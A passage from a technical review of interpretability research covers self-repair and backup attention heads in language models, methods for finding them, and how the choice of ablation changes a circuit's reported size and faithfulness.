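The backup heads, by contrast, attend to "Mary" more and raise its score when the name movers stop copying it. McDougall and colleagues could not fully identify the signal that normally prevents this. When they deleted the part of the name movers' output that directly promotes the name, most backup heads barely responded, so the signal must lie largely in some other part of that output.

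### Common, partial and noisy

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads to test whether self-repair also occurs in ordinary text. They first measured how much each head directly adds to the logit of the correct next word. If a head directly adds 0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2 when they replace the head's output with its output on an unrelated text, then self-repair made up the other 0.3.

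On a million tokens of Pythia-1B's training text, many heads in later layers showed self-repair, and other model families gave similar results. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. It sometimes overcompensated, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single, simple mechanism.

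They identified two mechanisms that contribute. One is normalization, a step in which the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. If a head's output points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, removing it makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. With S as the divisor before the ablation and S′ as the divisor afterward, the change in the correct word's logit is

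Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · Δdirect effect

Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to 0, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. Normalization makes up for almost two-fifths of the loss, even though no head or MLP has changed its output. In many layers, this mechanism alone made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough guide.

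The other mechanism is erasure, in which a later component cancels part of what an earlier one wrote. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, the head's net contribution is 0.3. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. A few neurons often account for much of the erasure. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP, the most active neuron made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases Rushing and Nanda examined.

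The neurons that compensate for a removed attention head vary with the text. In Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda removed one head and listed the ten neurons that compensated most at each token. No neuron appeared on more than 16% of these lists. A researcher who wanted to add the compensating neurons to a circuit would therefore need a different set for nearly every text, or a very large set for all of them.

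Rushing and Nanda suggest that a model has spare heads for a task because several layers may be able to perform the same computation, and the first to perform it signals to the others that it is done. Removing the head that normally goes first would also remove the signal, so a later head would perform the computation instead. The backup name movers fit this idea. They copy names in some ordinary texts, and they also start to do so in the Mary and John task when given the residual stream that the regular name movers normally read. "Backup" therefore describes a head's role in one task rather than a fixed type of head.

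Some heads don't seem to have backups. Rushing and Nanda mention informally that they saw no self-repair for induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it.

### Finding backups by ablating twice

Suppose a researcher knows the name movers and wants to find their backups. Gong and colleagues show that tests on the intact model may be unable to reveal them. Their proof uses a simple case in which the score of the right answer is

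s = q + (1 − q) · b

Here q is 1 if the main heads are present and 0 if they aren't, and b is defined the same way for the backup. In the intact model q is 1, so the second term is 0 whatever the backup does. Removing the backup therefore changes nothing, as with one branch of an OR gate when the other is on. Changing it slightly has no effect either, so neither removal nor gradient-based methods can distinguish the backup from a head with no connection to the answer.

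The difference appears once the main heads are gone. The table shows how much the score falls when a researcher removes one more head.

| Head | Main heads present | Main heads removed | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Irrelevant head | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head that always adds 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Conditional co-ablation ranks heads by the growth in the last column. The researcher supplies a set S of main heads. For every other head u, the method compares the effect of removing u after S with the effect of removing u alone:

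score(u) = E(z<sub>S</sub> − z<sub>S∪{u}</sub>) − E(z − z<sub>{u}</sub>)

Here z is the list of logits for all possible next tokens in the intact model, and the subscripts show which heads are missing. E measures the size of a change v in these logits:

E(v) = average of Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub> (v<sub>i</sub> − v̄)²

The average covers the texts and token positions in the test. Here p<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the intact model gives to token i, and v̄ is the mean change, weighted by these probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it counts as no change. E depends on the whole output, so the method doesn't require a known right answer.

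The method takes far fewer runs than testing all combinations of heads. It ablates S as a unit, so N candidates require 2N + 2 runs over the test texts, however many heads S contains. With the three name movers as S and the other 141 heads of GPT-2 small as candidates, that makes 284 runs. But the researcher must already know S, so the method doesn't help if the first search missed heads because they were redundant with each other.

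Gong and colleagues tested whether the ranking recovers the eight known backups. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for guessing. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, while the best method that used only the intact model reached 0.665. Ranking heads by their effect after the removal, without subtracting their effect before it, gave 0.758. The subtraction matters because many heads are important both before and after the removal.

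A list can have an AUC of 0.941 even if some of the heads near the top aren't backups, because with 8 backups among 141 heads, a few misplaced heads barely affect the AUC. Average precision is a stricter measure. For each known backup, it takes the list down to that head and calculates the share of heads that are known backups, then averages these shares. The average was 56%, compared with 10% for the best method using only the intact model.

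The result depends on which heads are removed. Gong and colleagues tried 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. Removing these sets gave an average AUC of 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to any disturbance of the same size.

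### Does a better ranking give a more complete circuit?

Gong and colleagues also added the eight top-ranked heads to a circuit without backups. They measured incompleteness with a narrow version of the completeness test, comparing how much the margin falls in the circuit and in the whole model when they remove the name movers. Adding the heads lowered the gap from 0.47 to 0.24.

The next table compares this choice of heads with others. The last column shows how much the margin falls if the chosen heads are frozen at their normal output after the name movers are removed. This drop measures how much of the repair the chosen heads carry out.

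| Heads | Incompleteness | Margin lost when frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Documented in earlier work | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Top eight by conditional co-ablation | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| Top eight by effect after removal | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Eight random heads | 0.50 | 0.27 |

The heads with the largest effect after the removal give the most complete circuit by this measure, but freezing them has almost no effect, so they do almost none of the repair. A low incompleteness score is therefore weak evidence that a researcher has found the real backups. Freezing is a more informative test, and it shows that the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation do more of the repair than the eight documented ones. This suggests that the documented list is missing some backup heads.

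Evidence from other settings is weaker. Gong and colleagues examined 12 cases involving four types of head and compared each candidate's score with how much repair it did. The two rankings agreed better than chance in 11 of the cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12. They also tested the method on induction heads in eight models other than GPT-2, from six families. The heads it chose completed the circuit better than random heads in all eight models, and better than each model's next-strongest induction heads in five.

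This is some evidence against Rushing and Nanda's impression that induction heads have no backups, but it is far from showing that other heads fully replace them. A set of heads can do better than a random set and still repair very little.

### Compensation without a switch

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that some later components counteract a component's signal even before a researcher removes that component, in proportion to the signal's strength. On this account, when the signal weakens, the later components counteract it less, which looks like repair even though nothing has switched on.

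Ahmad and colleagues studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether a factual statement is true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the fact it stated. One neuron in the Llama model, and two in each of the Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models, accounted for 53 to 57% of that model's preference for the right verdict. Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the core.

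An ordinary ablation tests a single replacement value, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds gradually. Ahmad and colleagues instead varied the strength of the core's signal on a scale they call the dose, λ. Let a be a core neuron's normal value for a statement, and m the midpoint between that value and the one for the statement's twin. At dose λ, they set the neuron to

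value = m + λ · (a − m)

Suppose the neuron has a value of 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false twin, so the midpoint is 2. For the true statement, a dose of +1 leaves the neuron at 3. A dose of 0 sets it to 2, which favors neither verdict, and a dose of −1 sets it to 1, the value for the false statement.

In this example, zero ablation sets the neuron to 0, which is a dose of (0 − 2)/(3 − 2) = −2. This reverses the signal at twice its normal strength instead of removing it. If the two values were 2.2 and 1.8, the same ablation would be a dose of −10, so two texts can receive very different interventions in the same experiment. Mean ablation is close to a dose of 0 on average, but its dose can also vary widely between individual texts. For one of the name movers in GPT-2 small, 40% of sentence pairs received a dose below −1 or above +1.

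### The linear law

To measure a later component's contribution at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues replaced its value with the one it has for the twin statement, with the core's signal scaled in the same way. They recorded how much this lowered the model's preference for the right verdict. The components here are smaller than heads and MLPs. They are single neurons, or directions along which part of a head or MLP writes to the residual stream. Between doses of −1 and +1, the contribution of a component r roughly follows a straight line:

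E<sub>r</sub>(λ) = own<sub>r</sub> + γ<sub>r</sub> · λ

The term own<sub>r</sub> is what the component contributes when the core favors neither verdict, and it can differ between true and false statements. The slope γ<sub>r</sub> shows how the component responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

For neuron 7088 in layer 38 of the Gemma model, own<sub>r</sub> is −0.33 for true statements and the slope is −0.73. The line gives a contribution of −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 at a dose of 0, and +0.40 at a dose of −1. If the line is right, the neuron follows the same rule throughout, although someone who saw only the intact model and a dose of 0 might think it had reacted to the loss and repaired 0.73 of it.

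Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose weights show that they promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong". Of the 81 that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the threshold. Lines fitted at doses of −1, 0 and +1 predicted the contributions at −½ and +½ with a typical error of 9% of the component's range.

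The weights partly predict how steep a component's slope is. Components that read from the residual stream in directions similar to those the core writes in tend to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. This supports the claim that the coupling exists before any ablation, but it doesn't show whether a component is a counterweight or a relay.

They also tested the law on GPT-2 small with the Mary and John sentence, using two of the name movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit followed the law, all as counterweights, and five of those seven were backup heads. The copy-suppression head in layer 10 had the steepest slope, −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Two other backup heads had slopes too small to distinguish from zero.

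The remaining head, head 10 of layer 11, responded along a curve that became nearly straight when Ahmad and colleagues also controlled the copy-suppression head in layer 10. This agrees with McDougall and colleagues' earlier observation that the two suppressing heads compensate for each other. It also suggests that a component's slope can depend on which other components are free to respond.

Ahmad and colleagues state several limits. Their main results come from one task, with the answer read at a single token, and they don't know whether the law holds when a model writes longer text. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays applies only to components they selected for their recognizable words. Beyond doses of −1 and +1, the responses level off and no longer fit the line. Within this range, the predictions at −½ and +½ show only that the response is smooth, since a slight curve fits those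 points better than a straight line. The GPT-2 test covers only ten heads, and leaving out the data from the intact model changes which of them pass.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

The two papers disagree about what happens when a component is removed. Gong and colleagues describe dormant heads that become active, while Ahmad and colleagues describe a response that was there from the start. If dormant heads really switched on, their contribution would stay unchanged until the main signal fell below some level, and then rise abruptly. The smooth responses that Ahmad and colleagues measured count against this, at least for the components they tested. So do the experiments by Gong and colleagues, in which the backups' response grew step by step as more of the name movers were removed.

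But a dormant backup's contribution can also change linearly with the strength of the main signal. If own<sub>r</sub> is 0.5 and γ<sub>r</sub> is −0.5, the head contributes 0 in the intact model, because the two terms cancel, and 0.5 when the signal is gone. The formula that Gong and colleagues use for their proof is linear too, since the backup contributes 1 − q, where q is the strength of the main signal. Since cancellation alone can keep a head from contributing in the intact model, neither the proof nor the ranking method depends on a switch.

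The word "counterweight" also covers heads that do different things. The copy-suppression head lowers the score of "Mary" in the intact model, and lowers it less when the name movers are missing. The backup heads raise the score slightly in the intact model, and raise it more when the name movers are missing. Both kinds of head have a negative slope, and only own<sub>r</sub> distinguishes them. It seems more accurate to say that the name movers hold back the backup heads than that the backup heads oppose the name movers.

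Conditional co-ablation has the opposite limitation. It ranks heads by how much their effect grows after the removal, but the copy-suppression head should have its largest effect while the name movers are still there. That head should therefore get a negative score and rank at the bottom, even though it and its partner account for 39% of the repair. To explain the full recovery, researchers would also need to look for heads whose effect shrinks.

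The distinction between backups and suppressors matters more for the size of a circuit than the dispute about switches does. A backup head that contributes nothing in the intact model can be left out of a circuit that describes only normal runs. But an accurate circuit has to include a suppressor, because it influences every normal run, even though omitting it raises the circuit's score.

### A task with no strong backup circuit

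Self-repair doesn't always happen. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for backup components in a task that depends on distinguishing people from things. A person, such as an engineer, is a likely continuation of "The bridge was inspected by the", while a thing, such as a storm, is more likely after "The bridge was flooded by the". The study covered GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

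Punzo and colleagues found circuits with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. These contained 1.7% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and 7 to 13% in the other models. They then removed each circuit and searched the rest of the model for another. The best one they found had a faithfulness below 0.001 in every model. When they removed only the 20 most important edges and searched again, the best circuit had a faithfulness between 0.02 and 0.06.

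In a simpler test from the same study, Punzo and colleagues removed the top 20 edges and let everything else run. Faithfulness fell to between 0.01 and 0.06, so the remaining components could have compensated but hardly did. None of the other sets of 20 edges they tried lowered faithfulness below 0.58.

Still, the test could miss backups for part of the computation. The top-ranked edges include the connection from the input to the first MLP, which prepares information about the verb for later layers. Without that connection, a backup in a later layer wouldn't receive the information it needs. The same problem would arise in the task with Mary and John, where the backup heads probably depend on some of the same early heads as the name movers. Removing the whole circuit would disable the backups too, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that there weren't any. To find them, a researcher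 has to remove a single stage and leave the earlier stages intact.

Punzo and colleagues caution that they have not ruled out every form of redundancy. A backup might be spread over too many edges for their search to find, or might appear only with different texts or a different measure of success.

### What about world states?

Most of the evidence for self-repair comes from tasks such as naming a person, judging a statement and continuing a repeated pattern. These tasks require a model to find or combine information, but not to update a world state. We can't assume self-repair is equally strong when a model tracks the contents of boxes, especially since its strength varies so much among the tasks where researchers have measured it.

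In the box task, Llama-7B still gave some right answers without its value fetchers, possibly because backup heads took over or because the circuit search had missed some heads. Conditional co-ablation is well suited to telling these apart, because a backup head's effect would grow once the value fetchers are gone, while the effect of a head that always contributes would stay about the same.

This test would take little compute. Llama-7B has 984 heads besides the 40 value fetchers that make up the main set, so the test would need 1,970 runs over the test texts. Gong and colleagues produced a full ranking from 48 texts in six minutes for Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same number of heads. FLoat-7B, a version of Llama-7B, might be a better place to start, because it still answered half of the questions correctly without its value fetchers, so there is more recovery to explain.

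However, recovery in these tasks may involve a different token instead of a different head. For example, the small Gemma model that Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied could fall back on a copy at the next token. The same heads might read both copies, in which case a ranking of heads would show no new backup. To detect this, a researcher would have to rank nodes, or block attention to the first copy and then to other tokens one at a time.

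The dose scale would also need some changes, because a position in a list has many possible values, while a verdict has only two. The midpoint between a verdict's two values favors neither. But if a model encodes positions roughly in order, the midpoint between its values for the first and third statements might look like the value for the second. A dose of 0 would then direct the model to the wrong object instead of removing the information.

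To answer correctly after a state update, a model may also need to suppress an object, as with the removal tag in CodeLlama-13B. Components that respond to the tag may work much like the copy-suppression head, suppressing an object in proportion to how strongly earlier components promote it. If so, ablating the heads that promote a removed object would also weaken its suppression, making both the promoting heads and the suppressing components look less important than they are.

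In the permutation task, self-repair would require a second way to combine the same updates. Li and colleagues suspect that their models contain several overlapping trees of mergers, and one tree might supply a result that another has lost. A researcher could check this by disrupting one merger and testing whether any other position in the same layer becomes more important for the final answer.

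## How much does the choice of ablation change the size of a circuit?

The choice of ablation can change a circuit's reported size several-fold, even if the model and the task stay the same. To find the size, a researcher ablates more and more of the model and stops when the rest no longer performs well enough. The result depends on four choices:

- the value that replaces an ablated output, such as zero, an average, a value from another text, or a constant chosen to do the least damage
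- the unit that the researcher removes, which can be a whole component or a single edge
- whether a component counts once for the whole text or separately at each token
- the faithfulness that the circuit must keep

The numbers in the next table are invented. Suppose a researcher ranks a model's heads by importance, ablates all but the top ones, and measures faithfulness.

| Heads kept | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
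|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness with mean ablation | 40% | 70% | 85% | 95% | 99% |
| Faithfulness with resample ablation | 10% | 40% | 70% | 85% | 95% |

To be 85% faithful, the circuit needs 40 heads under mean ablation and 80 under resample ablation. To be 95% faithful, it needs 80 and 160, respectively. A paper could therefore report 40 heads or 160 for the same model, task and ranking.

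In real searches, the size of the circuit also depends heavily on the threshold. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used a greedy search called ACDC, which removes more edges when the threshold is higher. Moving to a neighboring threshold changed the size of the circuit by a factor of two to three. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B have the same number of possible edges, 80,581. The circuit contained 4.3% of them in Pythia-410M and 2.6% in Pythia-1.4B. These sizes aren't comparable, because the threshold for Pythia-1.4B was 2.5 times as high and its circuit matched the full model's output less closely.

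### Scores below 0% and above 100%

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two were the same. They then retested the published circuit for the sentence about Mary and John, changing only the test method. Wang and colleagues had reported a faithfulness of 87% for this circuit, using mean ablation of whole heads and keeping each circuit head only at particular words.

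| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | substantially higher |
| Use resampled values instead of means | lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Ignore which tokens the circuit specifies | consistently lower |
| Compute the means from more texts | higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average | substantially higher |

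Some combinations gave scores above 100%, which means the circuit prefers the right name by a larger margin than the whole model does, and others gave scores below 0%, which means it prefers the wrong name. The median was well above 100% when Miller and colleagues ablated edges and kept the specified tokens, which is the test closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed about the circuit. With scores like these, Wang and colleagues might have trusted their circuit less and chosen different edges.

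The last row of the table depends on how the percentages are averaged. Suppose the whole model scores the right name 4 points higher than the wrong one in one sentence and 1 point higher in another, while the circuit scores it 3 and 2 points higher. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 5/5, or 100%. Averaging the percentages for the two sentences, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. For single sentences in the real data, the middle half of the percentages spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while doing much better or worse than the model on most sentences.

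Ablating edges can give lower scores than ablating whole components. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested circuits on continuing a repeated series of random words. Accuracy rose by up to 0.85, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the test kept every outgoing connection of the circuit's components instead of only the edges that the search had selected. The extra connections apparently help with the repeated words but lower the margin for "Mary". If a paper lists edges but tests whole components, its circuit can therefore look far more complete than the listed edges are.

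### What the replacement value leaves in, and what it adds

Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny transformer whose correct circuit is known because a program called Tracr compiled its weights from code. At each position, the model outputs the share of letters so far that are "x". One edge carries only the positions of the letters. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which erases the positions, but not under resample ablation, which replaces them with the identical positions from another text of the same length.

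An earlier comparison defined the correct circuit by zero ablation but tested search methods that use resampled values, and the methods seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both, all three methods found the correct circuit perfectly. They conclude that researchers must choose both a set of texts and an ablation to define a best circuit.

A replacement value can also add information. In another task, Pythia-2.8B must name the sport of a famous athlete, with three possible answers. When Miller and colleagues replaced all activations with means, the model was right about 33% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. When they used activations from a text about an athlete in a different sport, it was right 0% of the time, because the ablation supplied a wrong answer. A published circuit also dropped to 0% in this test. The original study aimed only to find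 where the model recalls the sport, so this result doesn't refute it. But the test required the circuit to overcome a false signal as well as to work without the rest of the model. Ablation doses have the same problem, since a replacement can reverse a signal instead of removing it.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which ablation harms a model. Deletion removes information that the model needs. Spoofing inserts information that makes the model treat the text as a different one, or that conflicts with what the other components report. Only deletion shows how much a component matters, so Li and Janson look for the replacement with the least spoofing. For a component A, they use the constant

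a* = arg min<sub>a</sub> E<sub>x</sub> [ L( M<sub>A</sub>(x, a), M(x) ) ]

M(x) is the whole model's output on text x, and M<sub>A</sub>(x, a) is its output when A has the value a. L measures how much the two outputs differ, and E<sub>x</sub> is the average over the task's texts. In practice, Li and Janson start with the mean value of A and improve it by gradient descent.

No replacement that is independent of the text does less damage than optimal ablation, which uses the constant with the lowest expected loss. If a researcher draws replacement values at random, the expected loss is the average of the losses for the individual values, and the best single value gives a loss no higher than that average. For example, if three values give losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, choosing among them at random gives an expected loss of 0.4, while always using the first gives 0.2. So for a given limit on the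 loss, the smallest circuit under optimal ablation is no larger than the smallest under zero, mean or resample ablation, provided the search finds the best constants.

Li and Janson measured how the choice of ablation changes circuit size in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the task with Mary and John. They also tested counterfactual ablation, which replaces each activation with its value on the same sentence with three unrelated names. Their resample ablation uses the value from a random sentence of the task, which has its own correct answer.

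| Replacement | Loss from optimal ablation of one component, as a share of the loss from this method (median) | Loss of the best 1,000-edge circuit under optimal ablation, compared with this method |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | not compared |
| Mean | 33.0% | 62% lower |
| Resample | 17.7% | 88% lower |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 32% lower |

At 1,000 edges, the best circuit's loss is more than eight times as high under resample ablation as under optimal ablation. These figures compare losses at a fixed size, but loss tends to fall as a circuit grows, so the circuit needed to reach a given loss would be smallest under optimal ablation and largest under resample ablation.

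The search method also affects the size of the circuit. Under counterfactual ablation, Li and Janson's method found a circuit of 385 edges. The smallest ACDC circuit with a similar loss had about twice as many.

Li and Janson also compared the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand with the best circuits from their own search. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the hand-made circuit's. Under the other methods, circuits smaller than the hand-made one had losses 84 to 85% lower. Li and Janson argue that the hand-made circuit probably contains the important parts, and that the other ablations make it look poor through spoofing.

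That argument depends on trusting the hand-made circuit, and researchers may want more than a low loss. Li and Janson fit their constants to the task, so the constants, like means, can supply whatever the task's sentences have in common, such as the need for a name. Miller and colleagues similarly recommend zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include the step that recognizes this need, and mean ablation for those who don't.

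### A benchmark for all sizes at once

By 2025, researchers had begun to compare whole curves instead of single circuits. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a benchmark with four tasks: the sentence about Mary and John, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. They define the faithfulness of a circuit C as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the difference in logit between the answer to the original text and the answer to an altered one, N is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A search method must supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The benchmark then calculates how far the curve is from perfect faithfulness:

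CMD = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> |1 − f(C<sub>k</sub>)| dk

C<sub>k</sub> is the circuit with a share k of the edges, and CMD stands for circuit-model distance. A distance of 0 is best. Because CMD uses an absolute value, it also penalizes circuits that outperform the model, as it would the 175 heads from Goat-7B in Llama-7B. A companion score measures the area under the curve and rewards such circuits.

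All the final tests used counterfactual ablation, but the searches didn't. The table shows the distances for edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each edge.

| Ablation in the search | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Optimal | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 |

In the task with Mary and John, the searches with counterfactual ablation did best, as Mueller and colleagues expected, because the test used the same ablation. The advantage was large in GPT-2 small and slight in Qwen. The comparison isn't a full test of optimal ablation, since Mueller and colleagues fitted the constants separately from the circuit to save computation, while Li and Janson fitted them together.

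The choice between nodes and edges mattered even more. In GPT-2 small, selecting whole components gave a distance of 0.38, compared with 0.03 for selecting edges with the same kind of gradient estimate. Much of this gap comes from how the benchmark counts components. It counts each one as all of its outgoing edges, so a circuit made of whole components reaches the limit on edges quickly.

The distance gives every percentage point of edges the same weight, which is a drawback for someone looking for a compact circuit. Circuits with less than 1% of the edges get only 1% of the weight. If one method needs 0.5% of the edges for a faithful circuit and another needs 1%, their distances differ by at most about 0.005. The full curve is more informative, especially at its left end, where the circuits are smallest.

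### Counting each token separately

Haklay and colleagues extended EAP to score every edge separately at each token. They also score the connections between tokens, with separate scores for each head's queries, keys and values. This prevents effects at different tokens from canceling, and it keeps edges with many small effects from ranking above an edge with one large effect. When edges are ranked by total effect, an edge with an effect of 1 at each of ten tokens ranks above an edge with an effect of 6 at a single token. In GPT-2 small, ranking edges by their largest effect instead of their total effect changed 17.5% of the top 1% of edges, while using different samples of data changed 3.6%.

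The reduction in size was largest for sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 41. For these sentences, the position-aware circuits were about as faithful as circuits that ignore positions, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. They were also smaller for the Mary and John task, in both GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, and for a test of gender bias. Part of the reduction comes from how edges are counted, since a method that ignores positions must keep an edge at every token even if it matters at only one.

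Restricting a circuit to fewer tokens can make it less faithful. Miller and colleagues tested a published circuit for completing the documentation of a Python function. Its scores were low when they kept its components only at the tokens its discoverers had specified, which suggests that these components also matter at other tokens. A circuit restricted to specific tokens can therefore be small because it leaves out positions that matter.

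Position-aware search is easy when all texts have the same layout. For other texts, Haklay and colleagues use a schema, which divides each text into labeled spans. The spans can vary in length, so "War" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another can both be labeled "Subject". But the spans must come in the same order in every text. A language model can write and apply the schema, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on human-written schemas.

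World-state texts often break this rule. Suppose the question is about Box 2. One text puts an apple into Box 2 and then removes a pear from Box 5, while another makes the same updates in the opposite order. If the spans are labeled "relevant update" and "irrelevant update", their order differs between the two texts, so a single schema can't cover both. Labeling them "first update" and "second update" would satisfy the rule, but each span would then be relevant in some texts and irrelevant in others.

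The second kind of label would make the circuit larger. In texts with 12 updates of which only one matters, a head may affect the answer only at that update. If the relevant update is equally likely to be any of the 12, a circuit for all the texts must include the head at all 12, and the head's average importance at each is only a twelfth of its importance at the relevant update. A threshold on average importance could then remove the head altogether. This is an inference from how the method works, since none of the tasks Haklay and colleagues tested involves updates. Grouping the texts by where the relevant update occurs and searching each group separately might avoid these problems.

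### Do repeated searches find the same circuit?

A circuit's size is less informative if repeating the search finds different parts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models by repeating the search with common and rare words and with fresh samples of each. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27% of the edges appeared in all three runs with the same kind of word. On one another's texts, the circuits still reached 99.0% to 101.7% of their accuracy on their own texts.

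For the four larger models, edges common to at least three of the five word conditions recovered 99% of the circuits' accuracy. The paper infers that half or more of the edges from a single search may be unnecessary. But an edge can be missing from another run because that run kept an alternative, as with an OR gate, where either input is enough. Removing the edge from the circuit that relies on it might then reduce accuracy substantially.

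The paper also tried EAP-IG, a refinement of EAP that averages gradients over several steps. With the same number of edges as the ACDC circuits, the EAP-IG circuits were right 15% of the time in Pythia-160M and 2% in Pythia-1.4B, compared with 92% and 88% for ACDC. EAP-IG needed three to five times as many edges to be comparably faithful. Yet it had the best average results in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, so the method that finds the smallest circuit on one task may not do so on another.

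Even details unrelated to the task can affect the circuit. Chen, Jin and colleagues changed only the order in which ACDC visits the heads within each layer, and the circuits differed substantially under both zero and resample ablation. EAP has no such random element, but its circuits changed with the names in the sentences. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that Méloux and colleagues found large differences between EAP-IG runs on the same data. The paper proposes a procedure with a mathematical guarantee of stability under limited changes to the dataset. Across 40 runs, any two circuits for the same type of image shared more than 95% of their combined parts. That result is for image-recognition models, so it doesn't show how well the procedure works on language.

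Some circuits in language models are stable across repeated searches. Punzo and colleagues searched for their animacy circuits with three random starting values and different samples of sentences. Two circuits of the same size generally shared 80 to 100% of their combined edges, and they were equally faithful. Repeating the search a few times can show whether instability affects a given task.

Researchers are also trying to find circuits without using altered texts. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, rank components by the patterns their gradients share across paraphrases of the same text. On 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, this did about as well as EAP and its variants, or better. But they still tested the rankings by replacing activations with values from altered texts. A simpler precaution is to repeat an experiment with another replacement value. *How Much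 Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main results, but describes zero as arbitrary and repeats the experiments with mean ablation.

### Ablating part of a world state

These comparisons used tasks without state updates, so we can only infer what they imply for world states. One concern is that ablation can miss heads that track structure shared by all the texts. If every text lists Box 0 to Box 6 in order, a head that marks the statement about Box 2 as the third in the list has the same output every time. Mean ablation and resampling from another text with the same order both preserve that output, so the head seems unnecessary, like the edge that carried positions in the Tracr model. Shuffling the boxes would show that the head belongs in the circuit. The evaluation of the 72-head circuit in Llama-7B also used mean ablation. Its random box letters should prevent this particular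 problem, but the texts still share other features, such as the wording of each statement.

Resampling creates a different difficulty, because the other text has its own complete world state. If Box 2 contains an apple in the original text and a pear in the other, every ablated head that carries the contents of Box 2 now supports "pear". The circuit must outweigh those heads, so it may need more components than it would if they carried no information. The effect also depends on how the researcher scores the answer. Oh and Demberg's measure ignores objects that aren't in the original text, so it would not count the pear. But an object that appears in both texts, in different boxes, would compete directly with the right answer.

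For long series of updates, how the resampled sequence differs from the original may matter more than any other choice. In an ideal model that uses the associative algorithm, if the sequences differ only in their first update, most of the mergers give the same result in both, so ablating them changes nothing. The circuit then needs only the mergers that pass on the first update, one per layer. If every update differs, the circuit needs all the mergers.

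| Updates that differ | Mergers needed for 8 updates | Mergers needed for 64 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first | 3 | 6 |
| All | 7 | 63 |

The circuit size in the first row grows with the logarithm of the number of updates, and the size in the second grows in proportion to the number itself. Two researchers could therefore study the same model with resample ablation and the same threshold and still disagree about whether its circuit stays small as the sequence gets longer.

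## Does the circuit become compact with other units or other training?

Using other units can make the description of a circuit much shorter, and special training can make the circuit itself smaller. But researchers have mostly tried both on tasks with few or no state updates.

Most of the circuits so far consist of heads and MLPs, which don't necessarily do exactly one job each. Suppose 20 heads each add a little to the same direction in the residual stream, and this direction encodes which box the question is about. A circuit made of heads would then have 20 components for information that lies along a single direction. World-state computations might therefore look diffuse only because heads and MLPs are the wrong units.

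### Directions instead of heads

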